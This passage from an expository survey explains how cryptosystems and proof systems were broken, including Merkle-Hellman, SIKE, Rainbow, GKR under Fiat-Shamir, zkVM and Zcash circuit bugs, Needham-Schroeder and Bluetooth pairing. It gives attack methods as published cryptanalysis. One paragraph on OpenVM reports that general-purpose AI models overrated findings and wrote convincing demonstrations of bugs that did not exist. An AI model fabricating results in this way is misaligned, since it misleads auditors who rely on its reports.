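5. She solves the easy knapsack for 23. The number 30 is too large, 14 fits and leaves 9, 7 fits and leaves 2, 3 is too large, and 2 fits. The bits are 10110.

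An eavesdropper sees only 147 and the public list, which no longer has the easy pattern.

### Shamir's attack

Adi Shamir found a way to break this system on 20 April 1982, according to Gina Kolata's report in *Science*, which a Usenet user reposted as *Knapsack Code Broken* (dhp, 1982). Shamir collected the $100 that Merkle had offered to anyone who could break it.

The attack looks for the disguise and ignores the general knapsack problem. Multiplying a public number a by 18 gives its secret number b plus some multiple k of 61:

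18a = 61k + b.

Since b is small for the first few numbers, their fractions k/a are very close to 18/61, about 0.295. The first three are 10/34, 15/51 and 17/58, or about 0.294, 0.294 and 0.293. The attacker does not know the values of k, but knows that these fractions must nearly agree. Cross-multiplying the first and third gives 10·58 = 580 and 17·34 = 578.

For a realistic list of 100 numbers, each product has about 400 bits, but the difference between two of them has only about 100 bits. This near-agreement is a strong clue, because almost no other values of k would come so close. Shamir noticed that Hendrik Lenstra's recently published method for finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities could recover the right values in polynomial time. The attacker needs only the five public numbers that come from the five smallest secret ones, and can find them by trying every choice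 of five.

The attacker doesn't need Alice's own modulus and multiplier, because any pair with nearly the same ratio may work. Here 23/78 is close enough. Multiplying the public list by 23 modulo 78 gives 2, 3, 8, 17, 38, which is also an easy knapsack. Bob's ciphertext becomes 147·23 mod 78 = 27 = 2 + 8 + 17, so the attacker recovers the same bits, 10110.

In *Performance Analysis of Shamir's Attack on the Basic Merkle-Hellman Knapsack Cryptosystem*, Lagarias proved that, for a fixed ratio between message and ciphertext length, the share of keys that a variant of Shamir's attack fails to break is at most proportional to 1/n.

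### Why NP-hardness gave no protection

NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so most knapsacks could still be easy to solve. Alice's are also far from typical, because she makes each one from an easy list. No reduction showed that breaking her system would solve arbitrary knapsacks. Gilles Brassard had proved that breaking such a system cannot be NP-hard unless the complexity classes NP and co-NP are equal, and most theorists strongly believe they are not.

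Hellman responded to the attack by repeating his standing advice to disguise the list more than once. Ernest Brickell later broke that version too. Brickell, and separately Lagarias and Odlyzko, also found methods that solve many knapsacks with very large numbers, whether or not they hide an easy list. Odlyzko concluded that both main fears about knapsack systems had come true, because attackers could often undo the disguise and many cases of the general problem were easy.

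### Isogenies and SIKE's extra points

SIKE was a method for agreeing on a shared key that was supposed to resist quantum computers. It used isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another that respect addition, so the image of P + Q is the image of P plus the image of Q. Modulo 11, for example, the formula

(x, y) → (y²/x², y(1 − x²)/x²)

gives an isogeny from the curve y² = x³ + x to the curve y² = x³ − 4x. It sends both (5, 3) and (9, 10) to (3, 9). This isogeny has degree 2, because two points share each image. Chaining many small isogenies gives one of enormous degree. If someone sees only the first and last curves, the best general methods for finding an isogeny between them take exponential time, and quantum computers do not seem to help much.

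In 2011, David Jao and Luca De Feo turned this into a key exchange called SIDH. SIKE is a version of it that allows long-term public keys. Alice and Bob start from the same public curve. Alice follows a secret isogeny whose degree A is a power of 2, and Bob follows one whose degree B is a power of 3. They exchange the curves they reach, and each repeats their own secret steps from the other's curve. Both arrive at essentially the same curve, which gives them the shared key.

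Alice's secret number k defines her isogeny through the point P + kQ, where P and Q are public points on the starting curve. To repeat her steps from Bob's curve, she needs the matching point on that curve. Bob therefore publishes his curve together with φ(P) and φ(Q), the images of P and Q under his secret isogeny φ, and Alice computes φ(P) + kφ(Q).

P and Q are torsion points, which means that multiplying either by A gives zero. Every point with this property is a combination of P and Q, so the two published images reveal what Bob's secret map φ does to A² points. That is more than enough to determine φ, but for years nobody knew how to compute it from them. In 2017, Christophe Petit showed that such images reveal the secret if one party's degree is much larger than the other's, but SIKE's degrees were about equal.

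### How Castryck and Decru recovered the key

Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE by working with pairs of points on two curves instead of points on one. Castryck (2023), in *Breaking SIKE*, explains the idea in a later and simpler form due to Damien Robert. Bob's isogeny φ leads from E to E′. It has a "dual" φ̂ that leads back, and following one and then the other multiplies a point by B. Suppose that A − B is a perfect square, c². For X on E and Y on E′, define

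Φ(X, Y) = (cX + φ̂(Y), cY − φ(X)).

The attacker can't evaluate this formula without φ. But the attacker knows the pair (cP, φ(P)), because Bob published φ(P), and its image under Φ is

(c²P + BP, cφ(P) − cφ(P)) = (AP, 0) = (0, 0).

The same is true with Q in place of P. These two pairs generate everything that Φ sends to zero, so the attacker can compute Φ from them alone using known formulas. The attacker then evaluates Φ(X, 0) = (cX, −φ(X)) to find Bob's secret map φ at any point X.

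In practice A − B is almost never a perfect square. SIKE's starting curve happens to have an extra map to itself, with which a suitable sum of two squares can do the same job. The original algorithm in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) used this map, together with a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, to test guesses about Bob's secret number:

1. Guess the first few digits of the number in base 3, usually one or two. They determine the first steps of Bob's isogeny.
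2. Use the published points to compute the two-dimensional map that should exist if the guess is right.
3. Check where this map leads. A right guess leads to another pair of elliptic curves. A wrong guess almost certainly leads to a different kind of surface.
4. Keep the right guess and continue with the next digits.

According to Sutherland's *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (2022), there are about p³/2880 surfaces of the other kind and only p²/288 pairs of curves, where p is the prime SIKE uses. A wrong guess therefore passes with a probability of about 10/p, which is negligible. As in the power analysis of DES, the attacker can test the secret in small pieces, so a secret with b digits in base 3 takes roughly 9b/4 of these calculations, while trying every secret would take 3^b.

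### Running times and the end of SIKE

The best earlier attack took about the fourth root of p steps on an ordinary computer, according to the slides of *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023). For the smallest parameter set, with a 434-bit prime, that is about 2¹⁰⁸. The first version of the new attack took 62 minutes on one core of an older Intel processor, as Communications of the ACM reported. Sutherland gives rounded times for the larger sets:

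| Parameter set | NIST security level | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 1 | 62 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 2 | about 2 hours |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | about 8 hours |
| SIKEp751 | 5 | about 20 hours |

The code also solved a smaller challenge, for which Microsoft had offered $50,000, in under five minutes. In the final version of their paper, Castryck and Decru report breaking SIKEp434 in about ten minutes. By October 2023, improved programs could break every parameter set in seconds on a laptop.

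NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round of its competition for quantum-resistant cryptography on 5 July 2022, and the attack appeared on 30 July. SIKE was one of four remaining candidates for key agreement and the only one based on isogenies. NIST wanted a scheme that did not rely on lattices, so that a single mathematical breakthrough would not leave it without a usable standard. Dustin Moody of NIST told Inside Quantum Technology (*Moody*) that the agency had seen no weaknesses in SIKE before this paper. SIKE's designers now state on NIST's website that SIKE and SIDH are insecure and that nobody should use them.

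Changing the starting curve would not have saved the scheme. Böck reported in *The End of SIDH and SIKE* that Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale had independently found a similar attack, and that Robert extended the method to all of SIDH. Robert used the fact that every positive whole number is a sum of four squares, so an attacker who works with four copies of each curve no longer needs A − B to have a special form.

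The attack does not solve the general isogeny problem, which provides only two curves. Without the images of P and Q, the attacker cannot write down the pairs that Φ sends to zero. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2025) note in *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* that many other isogeny schemes publish no such points, so the attack does not apply to them. These include the key exchange CSIDH and the signature scheme SQIsign. One proposed repair, M-SIDH, multiplies the published points by a secret number, but Castryck and Frederik Vercauteren broke some instances of that too. Cryptographers also found a use for the attack. Because the images of a few points now suffice to compute an isogeny, newer schemes such as SQIsignHD use them as a compact description of it.

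### Rainbow and the multilinear maps

Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, was a finalist in the same competition. Its public key is a system of quadratic equations, and a signature is a solution. Solving such systems is the MQ problem behind QUAD and MQDSS, but Rainbow's signer builds the equations in layers that make them easy to solve for anyone who knows the layers. As with the knapsacks, the attacker's task was to find the hidden structure. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022), Ward Beullens used the layers to recover the secret key for a level 1 parameter set in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. Larger parameters would have resisted the attack but made the scheme larger and slower, and NIST did not select Rainbow. Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar, an older and simpler relative without the extra layers, survived this attack.

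The multilinear maps were broken more gradually. Ordinary Diffie-Hellman lets two people agree on a key after each has sent one message. A multilinear map, which combines many hidden numbers, would allow any fixed number of people to do the same. In 2013 Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and Shai Halevi proposed the first approximate construction. Other researchers quickly used such maps to design protocols, including obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that people can run it without understanding how it works.

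The security of these maps relied on new versions of the Diffie-Hellman assumption that few people had studied. Koblitz and Menezes list four such versions, each proposed for a new construction, and the attack that refuted each one. The attacks also broke several obfuscation schemes, but in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to base obfuscation on better-studied assumptions.

### The complaint about tailor-made assumptions

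Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai argued that cryptographers had become too lenient about which assumptions they accept. They wrote that breaking a scheme with a security proof would once have required a mathematical breakthrough. Like Damgård, they feared that assumptions would end up merely restating the security of the scheme, and they thought this could eventually threaten the field's existence.

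Koblitz and Menezes give many examples of broken hardness assumptions. One encryption scheme relied on the hardness of a new problem about approximate common divisors. Its parameters were meant to give 128-bit security, but attackers recovered its keys in a few seconds. Another scheme's designers supported their new assumption with a proof that the underlying problem takes exponential time to solve in an idealized group. The proof was wrong, and both the problem and the scheme were easy to break.

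In 2001 Claus Schnorr observed that his blind signature scheme, in which the signer does not see the message, is secure when many signing sessions run at once only if a certain problem about linear equations is hard. Twenty years later, Fabrice Benhamouda and colleagues solved this problem in polynomial time. Their attack works with slightly more than 256 simultaneous sessions when the scheme uses 256-bit numbers.

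A common reply is that a reduction is useful because it identifies exactly what cryptanalysts should attack. They can study one short mathematical problem instead of a whole protocol, and if that problem turns out to be easy, the weakness is in the theorem's stated assumption. Koblitz and Menezes accept part of this, since they list the ability to concentrate testing on the assumptions among the benefits of proofs.

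But they also doubt that many people will take up the invitation. The problem's hardness often implies the scheme's security but not the reverse, so a cryptanalyst might solve the problem without breaking the scheme. The designers can then publish a new proof based on a slightly different problem, and the cryptanalyst's work loses its relevance.

SIKE supports the reply better than most cases do. Its designers stated that security depended on the isogeny staying hidden despite the published points, and researchers concentrated on those points from at least 2017. SIKE also had a prize and a NIST competition to attract cryptanalysts, which most tailor-made assumptions lack. Even so, eleven years passed before anyone applied Kani's theorem, which was older than SIDH. Stating the assumption made an attack easier to look for, but the years without a break were poor evidence that no attack existed.

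The form of an assumption also matters less than how hard people have tried to refute it. Classic McEliece, another fourth-round candidate, has a tight proof that assumes nobody can invert the original McEliece encryption scheme of 1978. This is close to assuming that the scheme is secure, but cryptanalysts have attacked the 1978 scheme for over 40 years with only modest progress. Alagic and colleagues remain confident in it, but they add that recent methods for telling its codes from random ones somewhat weaken the case for treating it as an especially conservative choice, though they are far from threatening the proposed parameters.

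### Lattices, codes and elliptic curves since 2024

In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that he said could solve some versions of learning with errors in polynomial time. The algorithm would not have broken ML-KEM or ML-DSA, which use more noise relative to the size of the numbers, but it would have refuted an assumption behind many other lattice schemes and raised doubts about how designers choose lattice parameters. Eight days later, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step. Chen said he did not know how to fix it and withdrew the claim. In this case the faulty proof supported an attack rather than a scheme, and experts found the mistake much faster than they had found the ones in OAEP and OCB2, perhaps because so many of them had a reason to check.

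In March 2025 NIST chose HQC as a second standard for key agreement, alongside ML-KEM. HQC relies on the difficulty of decoding random-looking error-correcting codes. BIKE, a rival code-based scheme, has shorter keys and ciphertexts, but researchers had found a class of weak keys that raised its average rate of failed decryptions to at least 2⁻¹¹⁷ at the lowest security level. That rate was too high for its claim of security against chosen-ciphertext attacks. BIKE's designers changed the decoder, but NIST considered the analysis of HQC more mature.

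The hardness assumptions behind RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography do not hold against quantum computers. In 1994, Peter Shor described a quantum algorithm that factors integers and computes discrete logarithms in polynomial time. Current keys are safe from this algorithm because nobody has a quantum computer large and reliable enough to run it on them.

Estimates of the necessary size of a quantum computer have fallen. In 2026 Google's Quantum AI group concluded that first-generation quantum computers could break elliptic-curve keys in as little as 9 minutes, according to Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. Google described two circuits without publishing them, one with 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates (a resource-intensive operation on quantum hardware) and another with 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates. As evidence, Google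 gave a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist. Trail of Bits forged a better proof by exploiting bugs in the checking program, but this did not affect the scientific claims.

These figures give the resources needed to add two points on a curve once, and Shor's algorithm needs many such additions. They also count error-free qubits. Real qubits make errors, so a machine needs many of them to do the work of one error-free qubit.

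Castryck thinks people may underestimate the chance of a sudden mathematical advance, even against factoring and discrete logarithms on ordinary computers. For secrets that must last, he recommends hybrid encryption, which combines an established method such as elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman with a quantum-resistant one, so that an attacker has to break both. A connection that combined SIKE with elliptic curves this way would have remained safe from ordinary computers after July 2022, though anyone who recorded it could still decrypt it once a large enough quantum computer exists.

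## Random oracles and proof systems that accept false statements

A proof in the random oracle model treats the hash function as a random function that nobody can write down, but every real hash function is a short public program. In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed that this difference can make a scheme insecure whichever hash function its users choose. For decades, all known examples were artificial. In 2025 three researchers used the same idea to attack a proof system that companies had deployed.

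### A signer that runs its messages

A simplified version of the 1998 construction starts with any secure signature scheme and changes how Alice signs a message m:

1. She treats m as a computer program and runs it, for a limited number of steps, with m itself as the input.
2. If the result equals h(m), she publishes her secret key.
3. Otherwise, she signs m as usual.

With a random oracle, this change does almost no harm. The oracle's answer h(m) is independent of the program's output, so a 256-bit answer matches it with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. An attacker who tries 2⁶⁰ messages succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁹⁶.

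If Alice uses SHA-256 instead, the attacker can ask her to sign its code. When she runs this program on its own code, it outputs h(m), so she publishes her key. Switching to another hash function doesn't help, because the attacker can send that function's code. The published construction is more elaborate so that it also covers hash functions too slow to finish within the step limit.

The usual reply is that no sensible designer would build a signer that runs its messages as programs and sometimes publishes its key. The result rules out a general theorem that random-oracle proofs carry over to real hash functions, but it does not break any scheme in use.

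### Replacing the verifier with a hash function

In an interactive proof, a prover convinces a verifier by answering random challenges. The prover commits to its work before learning which part the verifier will check. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed computing each challenge by hashing everything the prover has sent so far. This method, called the Fiat-Shamir transform, lets the prover produce the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it later. Blockchains use such proofs to confirm computations they delegate to outside computers.

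A cheating prover that changes its commitment after seeing the challenge gets a different challenge. It can still try many commitments to look for one that produces a challenge it can cheat on. If one challenge in 2²⁵⁶ allows cheating, the probability of success after 2⁵⁰ attempts is about 2⁻²⁰⁶.

The hash also has to cover the statement the prover is proving. Suppose Alice wants to prove that she knows the secret x behind her public key y = g^x. She picks a random k, publishes a = g^k, computes a challenge c, and answers with s = k + cx. Anyone can check that g^s = a·y^c. If she computes c from a alone, a cheat can pick a random group element a and a random s, and then choose the public key to fit:

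y = (g^s/a)^(1/c).

The proof for this key is valid, although the cheating prover doesn't know its x. David Bernhard and colleagues described attacks of this kind in 2012. To prevent them, *VRMaaS* (2026), a design for checking outsourced AI computations, hashes the full public statement before drawing any challenge.

David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the Fiat-Shamir transform gives secure signatures in the random oracle model. Goldwasser and Kalai then showed, in *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm*, that the transform turns some secure identification schemes into insecure signature schemes, whichever hash function is used. These schemes were artificial, and in 2023 a lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare course still told students that nobody knew of a natural, real-world example of such a failure.

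### What the GKR verifier checks

The natural example came from GKR, a protocol by Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum for proving that a computation gave a stated result. The computation is an arithmetic circuit C, a network of additions and multiplications over a finite field. In the version that practitioners use, the prover claims to know a secret input w, called the witness, for which C outputs y. The protocol is sound if a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted.

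The prover sends the claimed output and a commitment to w, which is a short value that fixes w. The verifier then tests the output at a single random point. For an output of two field elements, (y₀, y₁), define

ŷ(X) = y₀(1 − X) + y₁X.

This polynomial equals y₀ at X = 0 and y₁ at X = 1. Cryptographers call it the multilinear extension of the output, and longer outputs have similar extensions with more variables.

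If the prover claims a wrong output, the extensions of the claimed and real outputs are two different straight lines, which meet in at most one point. The verifier picks a random field element r, and the prover has to show that the two extensions have the same value at r. In a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, a false claim passes this test with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The protocol then works backwards through the circuit, one layer at a time, until only a claim about the input is left, which the verifier checks against the commitment. The prover never commits to the intermediate values, which is one of GKR's main attractions.

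With the Fiat-Shamir transform, the challenge is

r = h(⟨C⟩, y, α),

where ⟨C⟩ is a short digest of the circuit, y is the claimed output and α is the commitment to w.

### A circuit that computes its own challenge

A cheat would like a circuit whose real output has the right extension at r. Writing r into the circuit doesn't work, because this changes the digest ⟨C⟩ and so changes r. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, solved this problem with a circuit C* that computes the challenge itself:

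1. Read the witness w as the digest of some circuit.
2. Compute α, the commitment to w.
3. Compute γ = h(w, (0, 0), α).
4. Output (γ, γ − 1).

The prover uses C*'s own digest as the witness and claims that the output is (0, 0). This claim is false for every witness, because the two output values always differ by 1. But γ is now the hash of the circuit's digest, the claimed output and the commitment, which is exactly how the verifier computes r. The extension of the real output is

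γ(1 − X) + (γ − 1)X = γ − X,

which is zero at X = r. The extension of (0, 0) is zero everywhere, so the two agree at the only point that the verifier tests. All the remaining claims are true, and the prover can complete the protocol honestly.

Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 101 and the hash gives r = 37. The circuit's real output is (37, 36), and its extension, 37 − X, is zero only at X = 37. A verifier who chose the challenge at random from the 101 possible values would catch the lie 100 times out of 101, but the hash gives 37 every time.

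The paper's first theorem is that this works for every choice of hash function and commitment scheme, provided that the protocol accepts deep enough circuits. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of operations from input to output, and it must be at least the combined depth of the hash and commitment computations plus a small constant. The theorem concerns adaptive soundness, where the cheat may choose the circuit after learning the hash function.

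GKR's soundness proof still holds for the interactive protocol, where the verifier chooses r at random. The proof for the Fiat-Shamir version also holds in the random oracle model, because a truly random function is far too large to fit in a circuit. Soundness failed when a real hash function replaced the oracle.

### Hiding the attack in a useful program

Whether C* outputs (0, 0) is of no practical interest, but the second theorem concerns programs that people want to run. Given almost any circuit C, an input x* and a desired output y*, a cheat can build a circuit C* that gives the same output as C on every input, together with an accepted proof that C* outputs y* on x*.

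The new circuit first computes the real output y = C(x, w). It also computes a value γ and passes four items to a final selection step:

(a − b)·(c − d) + d, with a = γ, b = γ − 1, c = y and d = y*.

Since a − b = 1, the result is always y, so tests of the circuit will never find a wrong answer. The cheating prover claims that a and b are both 0, which would make the result y*. The protocol checks this claim at a challenge point r′, where the extensions of the real and claimed values agree if γ is the first coordinate of r′. The circuit ensures this by simulating part of the GKR protocol, including the hashing, to calculate r′ in advance.

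Khovratovich and colleagues conclude that any security guarantee would have to depend on how a circuit computes its function, not just on which function it computes. Banning circuits that contain the hash function would not be enough. They sketch a version of the attack in which the circuit simulates a general-purpose computer and takes the attacking program as part of the witness. This circuit does not depend on the particular hash function, but it is very deep, which makes the attack less practical.

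### Patches and a proof-of-work defence

The work began in October 2024, when the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency ether, asked Ron Rothblum to review a draft announcement of a bounty for attacks on Fiat-Shamir with the hash function Poseidon. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025), he replied that researchers had known for decades of contrived protocols that fail with any hash function, and was startled that the foundation's cryptographers had not heard of them. He then worked with two of those cryptographers, Dmitry Khovratovich and Lev Soukhanov, who suggested GKR as a target.

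Before posting their paper in January 2025, Khovratovich and two colleagues warned Polyhedra, a company whose product Expander used a version of the system they had attacked. Polyhedra quickly released a patch based on a countermeasure from the paper, which is to keep the circuits too weak to compute the hash function. A designer can do this by using a deeper hash function, or by having the prover commit to some intermediate values to make the circuit shallower. The researchers know of no attack on a system with such limits, but they have not proved such a system secure.

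Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, called this countermeasure highly impractical, because designers want hash functions to be simple and proof systems to handle large computations. They proposed adding a puzzle:

1. Hash the statement and the prover's commitment to get a puzzle.
2. Solve the puzzle, which has to take more steps than the circuit contains.
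3. Hash the statement, the commitment and the solution to get the challenge.

The verifier receives the solution and can check it quickly. A circuit that tries to compute its own challenge would first have to solve the puzzle, which it is too small to do. Putting the solution in the witness also fails, because this changes the commitment and therefore the puzzle. A Bitcoin-style puzzle would be unsuitable because a lucky guess can solve it immediately.

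Arnon and Yogev proved their method secure in a model where circuits can query the random oracle. The model captures attacks like the one on GKR, and it is a better test than the usual model because the ordinary Fiat-Shamir transform is insecure in it. Their theorem covers only three-message protocols, while GKR has many rounds, and it doesn't rule out attacks that exploit the code of a real hash function in some other way.

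By late 2026, at least some researchers were leaving the transform out of their security claims. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) proves soundness only for the interactive protocol. It cites the 2025 attack and makes no security claim about the non-interactive version that runs in practice.

### How dangerous the attack is

In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Bruce Schneier called the result exciting in theory but expected no practical cryptanalysis from it. He thought it extended a known problem to "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived) situations". Justin Thaler, a researcher at Georgetown University and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Quanta Magazine that he was more worried about ordinary bugs in Fiat-Shamir software. A program containing the attack would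 probably be slower than its competitors, so people would be unlikely to choose it.

Canetti called the attack "probably a pretty serious" one. Programmers often adapt code for different systems, and an attacker could slip a malicious version past a reviewer. Eylon Yogev believed someone could easily use the attack to steal money.

Matthew Green is closer to Canetti's view, although he did not know how to judge the paper's claim that GKR is popular. In *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* on Cryptography Engineering, he explained the attack with a simplified example that he admitted was contrived. In Part 2, he pointed out that many systems already put the hash function inside the circuit. They use recursive proofs, in which one proof confirms that a program has checked another proof. The checking program has to compute the Fiat-Shamir hash, so the random oracle model cannot describe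 these systems.

The danger depends mainly on who chooses the circuit. An attacker can submit C* directly if the verifier accepts anyone's program, but has to get malicious code past the verifier's engineers if it accepts only one circuit that they wrote. Schneier's word "contrived" is fair for the circuit, but an attacker can build such a circuit on purpose, and the protocol was supposed to be sound for every circuit it accepts. It's less clear how far the problem extends beyond GKR. The attack relies on the GKR prover not committing to its intermediate values, and nobody has published a similar attack on the standard systems that require this commitment.

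### A true proof about a faulty program

In three cases from 2026, attackers could get false results accepted without exploiting the hash function. The first involved the proof that Google's Quantum AI group used to support its estimates for breaking elliptic-curve keys.

Google used a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which proves that a program produced a given output from some secret input. The secret input was a quantum circuit. The program simulated the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and operations. In April 2026 Trail of Bits found two bugs in this program.

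Each operation in the circuit has a numerical code from 0 to 17. The program looks up this code in two tables, the first for the address of the instructions that count the operation and the second for the address of the instructions that carry it out. Google's programmers had skipped the check that the code is in range, presumably because every check adds to the computation needed for a zkVM proof. A carefully chosen code above 17 made the first lookup run past the end of its table and into the second, so the program carried out the operation without counting it.

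The second bug concerned Toffoli gates, which replace a bit c with c ⊕ (a AND b). The program did not check that a, b and c were different bits. If all three are the same bit q, the result is q ⊕ (q AND q) = 0, so the gate erases the bit. Quantum gates cannot do this because they must be reversible. Erasing bits allowed Trail of Bits to use a non-quantum method that needed little memory.

The forged proof listed 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, but the circuit used 5,980,691 Toffoli gates. Google's original verification software accepted the proof, and Google has since fixed the program. The zkVM had correctly proved that the program output these numbers for some secret input, but the output was false.

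### OpenVM and a theorem's missing condition

The flaw in OpenVM, another zkVM, was in a library that programs use to check pairings. A pairing combines two elliptic-curve points into one number in a larger field, and many signature and proof systems accept if a product of pairings equals 1. The computation first gives a number f, and the full check raises f to a very large power and tests whether the result is 1.

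A theorem by Novakovic and Eagen allows a cheaper check. The prover supplies two numbers, c and u, and the program tests whether

f·u = c^λ

for a fixed exponent λ. For the curves in question, u must also lie in a certain smaller field, which the program can confirm by checking that three of u's six coefficients are zero. OpenVM's programmers left this out. A cheat could therefore choose c = 1 and u = 1/f, which satisfies the equation for every f. This would have allowed forged signatures and proofs in any program that relied on the library. The theorem was correct, and so was the proving system underneath.

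Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, report that zkSecurity's AI auditing tool found the flaw after more than nine hours of scanning. General-purpose models had earlier rated several other findings critical or high, but none were exploitable. The models also wrote convincing demonstrations of bugs that didn't exist. zkSecurity sells the tool, so the comparison is not independent, but the bug is real. OpenVM rated it critical and fixed it in version 1.6.0. The public advisory, OSV's *CVE-2026-46669* (2026), is dated 10 June.

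### Counterfeit money in Zcash

Zcash is a cryptocurrency that can hide who pays whom and how much. Its Orchard pool, which opened in May 2022, uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that each hidden payment follows the rules. On 29 May 2026 Taylor Hornby, a security researcher working for Shielded Labs, found that the circuit behind these proofs accepted false payments. He used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, released the day before.

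One part of the circuit multiplies an elliptic-curve point B by a secret number, using repeated doublings and additions. The circuit required the point to stay the same from one step of the main loop to the next, but did not require it to be B. A cheating prover could use another point B′ in the loop and get aB + bB′ instead of the correct multiple of B. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-54496 Detail*, this bypassed the check that ties a payment address and its keys to the coins they control. The repair added the missing constraint, which required changing the circuit for the whole network.

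The two public accounts differ in emphasis. Zcash Open Development Lab, which led the repair, stressed in *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* that it had found no evidence of exploitation and that the total supply was safe. Zcash counts the coins that enter and leave each pool, so nobody can take more out of Orchard than others have put in. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, reported that Hornby's exploit had created unlimited, undetectable counterfeit coins on a private test network. They thought earlier exploitation was unlikely but said that no cryptographic method could rule it out, because Orchard would hide any evidence.

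Both accounts can be true because the count protects the total supply but doesn't stop a counterfeiter from withdrawing honest users' coins and leaving worthless ones behind. Wilcox and colleagues therefore proposed moving all Orchard coins into a new pool and counting them as they moved.

Expert reviewers had missed the flaw for four years. Because attackers could have used the repaired code to find it, the developers disabled Orchard before releasing the full repair. They reopened it about a day later. Shielded Labs has since begun a project to formally verify the circuit, hoping to prove that no similar bugs remain.

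## Protocols proven secure in one model and broken in another

A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages. Its security model specifies who may take part, what each device does with a message, and what the devices did before the exchange began. Researchers have broken five widely studied protocols with attacks that the model in an earlier proof or analysis did not cover. In most of these cases, the proof contained no known error.

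### Needham-Schroeder and the dishonest participant

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people on a network confirm each other's identity. If Alice and Bob already have each other's public keys, it consists of three messages:

1. Alice picks a random number N₁ and sends it to Bob with her name, encrypted with Bob's key.
2. Bob picks a random number N₂ and sends both numbers back, encrypted with Alice's key.
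3. Alice returns N₂, encrypted with Bob's key.

Only Bob can read N₁ in the first message, so getting N₁ back should convince Alice that she has reached Bob. Getting N₂ back should likewise convince Bob that he has reached Alice.

In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham published a logic for working out what each party is entitled to believe after each message. They analysed this protocol and concluded that Alice and Bob end up sharing two secrets they could use to authenticate later messages. The logic allowed for hostile outsiders but assumed that the participants were trustworthy.

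Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, dropped this assumption. In his attack, Mallory is an ordinary user of the network, and Alice chooses to contact him:

1. Alice sends Mallory N₁ and her name, encrypted with Mallory's key.
2. Mallory decrypts this message, encrypts it again with Bob's key, and sends it to Bob.
3. Bob thinks that Alice is contacting him. He replies with N₁ and N₂, encrypted with Alice's key. Mallory cannot read the reply, so he forwards it to Alice.
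4. Alice takes it for Mallory's answer. She decrypts it and returns N₂, encrypted with Mallory's key.
5. Mallory decrypts N₂ and sends it to Bob.

Bob now believes that he shares two secret numbers with Alice, but Mallory knows both. If Bob is a bank that accepts the numbers as proof of identity, Mallory can ask it to move £1,000 from Alice's account to his own.

The repair is to put Bob's name in the second message. Alice then sees that the reply came from Bob, not from Mallory as she expected. Lowe conjectured that the repaired protocol resists every attack that doesn't depend on properties of the encryption. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, he then used a program to search all possible runs of a small system. The program found the attack on the original protocol and none on the repaired one, and he proved that the result for the small system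 extends to systems of any size.

In 2003 Bogdan Warinschi described an attack that works when the repaired protocol uses a form of ElGamal encryption that resists eavesdroppers but lets an attacker alter ciphertexts. He also proved the protocol secure with any encryption scheme that resists chosen-ciphertext attacks.

### Bluetooth pairing and the missing coordinate

When two Bluetooth devices pair, they agree on a key using elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman. Alice's device picks a secret number a and sends the point A = aP, where P is a public point. Bob's device picks b and sends B = bP. Both compute abP and use its x-coordinate as the shared secret.

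An attacker between the devices could replace the public points A and B with their own. To detect this, the devices also exchange nonces, and each displays a six-digit number computed from the nonces and the public points. The owner confirms that the two numbers match. In the Bluetooth specification, this check was meant to limit the attacker's chance of success to one in a million.

Lindell (2009), in *Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode*, gave what he called a rigorous proof that Bluetooth's numeric comparison pairing is secure. The proof did not need random oracles, and cryptographers usually count that as a strength. Koblitz and Menezes point out, however, that it treated the elliptic curve as an abstract group, whose elements have no coordinates. The six-digit number in the proof therefore depended on the entire public keys A and B, whereas real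 devices compute it from the x-coordinates alone.

In 2018 Biham and Neumann, in *Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing*, exploited this difference:

1. Replace A = (x₁, y₁) with (x₁, 0) and B = (x₂, y₂) with (x₂, 0) as the devices exchange them.
2. Let the owner compare the six-digit numbers. They match, because the x-coordinates have not changed.
3. Bob's device multiplies (x₁, 0) by b. If b is even, the result is the zero of the group. If b is odd, it is (x₁, 0) again.
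4. Alice's device does the same with a. If both secret numbers are even, which happens 25% of the time, both devices derive their key from zero, and the attacker can compute it too.

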